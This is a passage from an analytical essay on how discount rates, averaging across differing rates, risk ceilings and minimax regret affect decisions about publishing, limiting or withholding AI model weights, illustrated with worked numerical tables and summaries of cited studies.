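| Irreversibility cost at release | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of catastrophe in year 20 | 0 | 0.25% | 1% |
| Expected loss in year 20 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

The next table gives the net value of each option, compared with refusing.

| Discount rate | Refuse | Limited access | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
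| 0% | 0 | 1.5 | -3.0 |
| 1% | 0 | 1.8 | -1.7 |
| 2% | 0 | 1.9 | -0.6 |
| 3% | 0 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 35% | 0 | 1.1 | -0.2 |

Limited access is better than both publishing and refusing at every discount rate in the table, so the developer can choose it without settling on a rate. If the developer considered only publishing and refusing, the choice would depend on the rate, because publishing is better between the break-even rates of 2.8% and 32% and refusing is better outside that range.

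That conclusion might change with a different probability or date. The third table shows the best option at rates from 0% to 35%, assuming that limited access always carries a quarter of the danger of publishing.

| Chance of catastrophe if published | Catastrophe in year 5 | In year 20 | In year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | publish below 9%, limited above | publish below 15%, limited above | publish below 16%, limited above |
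| 1% | limited at every rate | limited at every rate | publish from 3.1% to 16%, limited otherwise |
| 4% | refuse at every rate | refuse below 6%, limited above | refuse below 2.6%, publish from 8.3% to 15%, limited otherwise |

For a catastrophe in year 20 and a discount rate of 5%, the best option changes from publishing to limited access, and then to refusing, as the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.2% to 4%. The developer would learn more from better evidence about that probability than from arguing over whether the rate should be 2% or 7%. The rate matters more if the catastrophe would come in year 40. In that case, at a 4% probability, the best option changes three times as the rate rises.

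### Two recent sensitivity tests

Commey tested his model of open-weight release at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly through chosen ranges, and recorded which of four policies was best at each. Publishing with safeguards was best at 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window at 31.3%, controlled access at 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions at 6.8%. When he repeated the test, controlled access was best at 7.7% of the combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

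Commey warns that the shares "carry no probability or confidence interpretation", so the last figure does not mean that controlled access has a one-in-three chance of being the right policy. He chose to spread the points evenly, and he has no evidence that high misuse is as likely as low misuse. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest, so raising the top of that range adds points where it tends to win. A near tie also counts as a full win. Of the 642 wins for the defender-first window, 118 were by less than 0.01 units, compared with a median margin of 0.227 across all the points.

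Commey kept the discount rate at 35% in all three versions of the analysis so, as he acknowledges, it does not fully account for uncertainty. This is a serious gap because, as shown earlier, the rate can decide between a window and immediate release. He could repeat the test at 2%, 5%, 10% and 35% and report the shares for each. Drawing the rate at random as a fourteenth input would be worse, because it would treat a value judgement as an unknown fact and hide its effect in the totals.

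Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) varied the rate in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. Their model, DICE-AI, adds an AI sector to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. It doesn't cover AI catastrophe or release decisions, but it shows what a reader gains from seeing several rates. The benchmark uses a δ of 1.1% and an η of 1.35, the mean answers from the survey of economists by Drupp and colleagues. The alternatives use the mean answers of philosophers, the values in the 2016 version of DICE, and those in the Stern Review.

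These are the results if AI raises growth only modestly, as earlier information technology did.

| Source of the rate | Best carbon price in 2025, per tonne | Economic gain from AI | Share of gain lost to AI's warming, weak climate policy | Share lost, best climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 | $40 | 3.7% | 17% | 4.7% |
| Economists' mean | $53 | 7.1% | 21% | 3.6% |
| Philosophers' mean | $55 | 8.1% | 22% | 3.5% |
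| Stern Review | $118 | 46.9% | 32% | 0.7% |

Stern's rate more than doubles the carbon price and multiplies the gain from AI by almost seven. It also raises the share of that gain lost to warming if climate policy is weak. But it lowers the share under the best policy, because a planner who cares more about later years cuts emissions much further. A report that gave only one of the last two columns would mislead readers about the direction of the effect.

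At all four rates, AI's gains exceed its climate costs. But a higher estimate of climate damage raises those costs to 106% of the gains in the case of modest AI and weak policy. The published tables change either the rate or the damage estimate, never both, so they don't show whether Stern's rate would increase that net loss or turn it into a net gain.

The growth forecast affects the discount rate as much as the ethical parameters, δ and η, do. At their benchmark values, the Ramsey rule gives 3.9% in the modest case, where growth is 2.1% a year, and 6.6% if AI is on the scale of an industrial revolution and growth is 4.1%. That difference of 2.7 points is larger than the gap of about 2.3 points between Stern's rate and the 2016 DICE rate in the modest case.

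Starting from a mean also hides how far the experts disagree. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes the survey's figures for pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, so a few high answers raise the benchmark to more than twice the median.

### Should an assessor average the rates?

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed combining different discount rates into one by averaging the discount factors (the weights each rate gives to a future year) instead of the rates themselves. The economists he surveyed recommended an average rate of 3.96%. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) cites the standard deviation of 2.94% as a sign of wide disagreement.

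Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A loss of 100 units in ten years is worth 90.5 units today at 1% and 49.7 at 7%. The average is 70.1, which corresponds to a single rate of 3.6%. If the loss comes in 100 years instead, it is worth 36.8 units today at 1% and 0.09 at 7%, and the average of 18.4 corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. The single rate is closer to 1% here because the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) shows that for any finite group of constant rates, the single rate approaches the lowest in the group as the loss moves further into the future.

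Averaging discount factors is sound when the uncertainty is about a fact. If nobody knows whether growth will be fast or slow, the expected present value of a loss is the average of its present values in the two cases. But if one person thinks later lives count equally and another thinks they count less, their disagreement is moral, and neither view has a one-half probability of coming true. Averaging their discount factors then divides influence over the decision between them, and gives the more patient person nearly all the influence over the distant future.

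In the worked example, publishing is worth 1.7 units less than refusing at a 1% discount rate and 1.7 units more at 7%. Averaging these values gives roughly zero, which would suggest that the choice hardly matters, but a person using 1% and a person using 7% both think it matters and disagree about which option is better. Averaging the rates instead gives 4%, at which publishing is worth 0.7 units more than refusing. If one option is better at every rate, averaging can't change that conclusion and is unnecessary.

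Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, found that the result of Weitzman's survey depends heavily on what the economists meant by their answers. If the answers reflect lasting ethical differences, the combined rate can fall quickly as the time horizon lengthens. If they are forecasts of future rates, each extra forecast reduces the uncertainty, and the combined rate falls much more slowly. Treating the spread as ethical triples the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated damage from one more tonne of emissions.

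In a rough calculation using the survey's mean and standard deviation and the gamma distribution that Weitzman used, averaging all the views gives a rate of 2.1% for a harm 100 years away. If 100 forecasters had made independent errors of the same size about one true rate, the rate would be 3.9%, and the harm would have about a sixth of the weight it has at 2.1%. Real forecasters share data and models, so their errors are not independent, and the rate would lie somewhere between the two.

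Averaging can also make a group change its plans even though no member has changed their mind. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) reviews work on this problem. Suppose half of a board discounts at 1% and half at 7%, and the board averages their discount factors. Releasing a model in year 20 would bring 100 units, and waiting until year 25 would bring 115. The members who discount at 1% always prefer to wait, and those who discount at 7% always prefer to release in year 20. Today the board values the two options at 53.3 and 54.8, so it plans to wait. In year 20 it values them at 100 and 95.2, so it releases the model then.

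Some economists hope for agreement on at least the long-run discount rate, but that agreement may apply too far in the future to help with release decisions. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) describes a result by Antony Millner in which people who each allow a small chance that their own rate is wrong end up agreeing on the rate for the distant future. In a simplified version, someone who discounts at 7% but allows a 1% chance that the right rate is 1% still uses a rate above 6.6% for a harm 50 years away and a rate of 5.4% for one 100 years away.

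An assessor can average results across growth forecasts if there is some basis for assigning them probabilities, but should report the results separately for each ethical position.

### Which comparisons hold at any rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord has looked for cases where a comparison between long-term effects has the same result at any discount rate. The earlier example, in which a release makes every future year 10% better but carries an immediate risk of extinction, is such a case.

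A simple test finds others. Add up one option's undiscounted advantage over another, year by year. If the running total never falls below zero, the option is at least as good at every positive discount rate, because discounting gives the earlier gains more weight than the later losses they have to cover. In symbols, if N(t) is the running total at year t, the present value is

ρ × ∫ N(t)e^(-ρt) dt

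which can't be negative if N(t) never is. The result holds for any schedule of weights that only falls with time, including the UK government's stepped rates.

In the worked example, limited access passes the test against refusing, because its advantage rises to 4 units by year ten and is still 1.5 after falling in year 20. It fails the test against publishing. It starts 3 units ahead because it avoids the irreversibility cost, falls 3 units behind by year ten, and regains the lead only when the catastrophe is due. Limited access is still better than publishing at every constant rate, but an assessor who ignored everything after year 15 would prefer publishing, by 7 units to 4. An assessor who reports that a conclusion holds at every rate should therefore also report whether it holds when everything after a cut-off date is ignored.

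Commey's formulas contain another comparison of this kind. Once a developer has decided to publish weights, it can add safeguards that skilled attackers will remove but casual ones may not. With his central values, and if one unit of defenders' capability prevents one unit of harm, the safeguards deter misuse that would cause 0.38 units of harm a year. Weaker defence offsets 0.20 of that and the loss of other benefits offsets 0.06, which leaves a yearly gain of 0.13. The safeguards also reduce the one-time loss by 0.14. Both effects favour safeguards, so no discount rate can reverse the result, though different values for misuse or defence could.

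### Does a risk ceiling remove the value judgement?

A regulator could avoid comparing present and future by capping the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies a cap on the monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of human control, combined with a rule that no stage of AI development may come more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up. As in Gan's model of racing labs, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project.

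Whether a lab can meet both the danger ceiling and the deadline depends on how productive safety research is. The final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity that fits the AI Futures Project's judgements, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the lab does nothing else. The full reduction therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30. If research is less than 57% as productive as that, no plan can meet both.

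The paper's preferred plan is to use all the lab's computing power for safety research first, then follow the original development path. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a lab that starts that path 12 months late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, and can put the rest into safety or customer services. The table shows two versions of the plan, with risks calculated at the fitted productivity.

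| Plan | Risk of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years | Lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | none | none |
| 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% | about half |
| 12 months first, then all spare computing power for safety | 2% | 13% | all |

The longer plan costs more because it is designed to meet the ceiling even if research is only 69% as productive as expected. In that case, the plan's risk is 8%.

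The paper reports risk and lost services without converting one into the other, so it needs no rate for comparing a catastrophe with a service. It discounts the services at 3% a year, but the loss depends more on how many years are counted. Solving its equations with a 35% rate raises the longer plan's five-year loss from 13% to about 24%, while counting only two years raises the loss to 100%.

The hazard ceiling is one of several remaining value judgements. It is set at about 4.9% a month for three companies together, the level that uses up exactly the 12 months of permitted delay. The acceptable danger therefore depends on how much delay a country thinks it can tolerate, not on how bad the catastrophe would be. The ceiling alone also limits the risk only weakly, since a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the risk at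 full speed. The plans do far better only because their hazard is well below the ceiling for most of that time. The paper notes that a limit on the total hazard would restrict the probability directly.

Whoever chooses between the two plans must still weigh the risk of catastrophe against the loss of services. The longer plan lowers that risk by about six percentage points but gives up a further 9% of five years' services. That is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be at least one and a half times as bad as losing all five years' services. Anyone who thinks that permanently losing control of AI is worse than that should prefer the longer plan. Hardly any plausible discount rate would change this, because both the danger and the lost services fall within the first few years.

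Choosing a ceiling on monthly risk requires a value judgement, just as choosing a discount rate does. A ceiling can still be worthwhile, because the public can argue about a monthly risk of 1% or 5% more easily than about how much to discount outcomes in 2076.

### Do wide ranges paralyse decisions?

An assessment that gives a range of answers can still support a decision, though officials often complain that it leaves them unable to act. In the worked example's central case, limited access is best at every rate, which a single present value would not have shown. In other cases, the range shows which question to investigate next.

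When the decision depends on the discount rate, a decision-maker can still use a rule that doesn't require choosing one. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, propose minimax regret for choosing a climate policy when nobody can credibly assign weights to competing climate models. The decision-maker finds the largest amount by which each option could fall short of the best alternative, and picks the option where that amount is smallest. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) extends the method to a set of possible discount rates, and notes that economists have struggled to do more than debate which rate is right.

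In the case with a 4% chance of catastrophe in year 20, minimax regret recommends refusing, which never falls short by more than 1.6 units. Limited access falls short by as much as 6, at a rate of zero, and publishing by as much as 33. If the developer considered only rates from 5% to 10%, the largest shortfalls would be 0.5 for limited access and 1.2 for refusing, and the recommendation would change. Whoever sets the range therefore has a large influence on the decision. The rule also tends to favour people who care most about later years, because present values are larger at low rates and regrets usually are as well.

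A developer that wanted to publish could also search a wide range of rates for one that justified publishing. The assessor can prevent this by fixing the range, and giving reasons for its limits, before calculating any results. If the recommendation still depends on the rate, the executives who sign the decision should state which rates they relied on and what the assessment recommends at the others.
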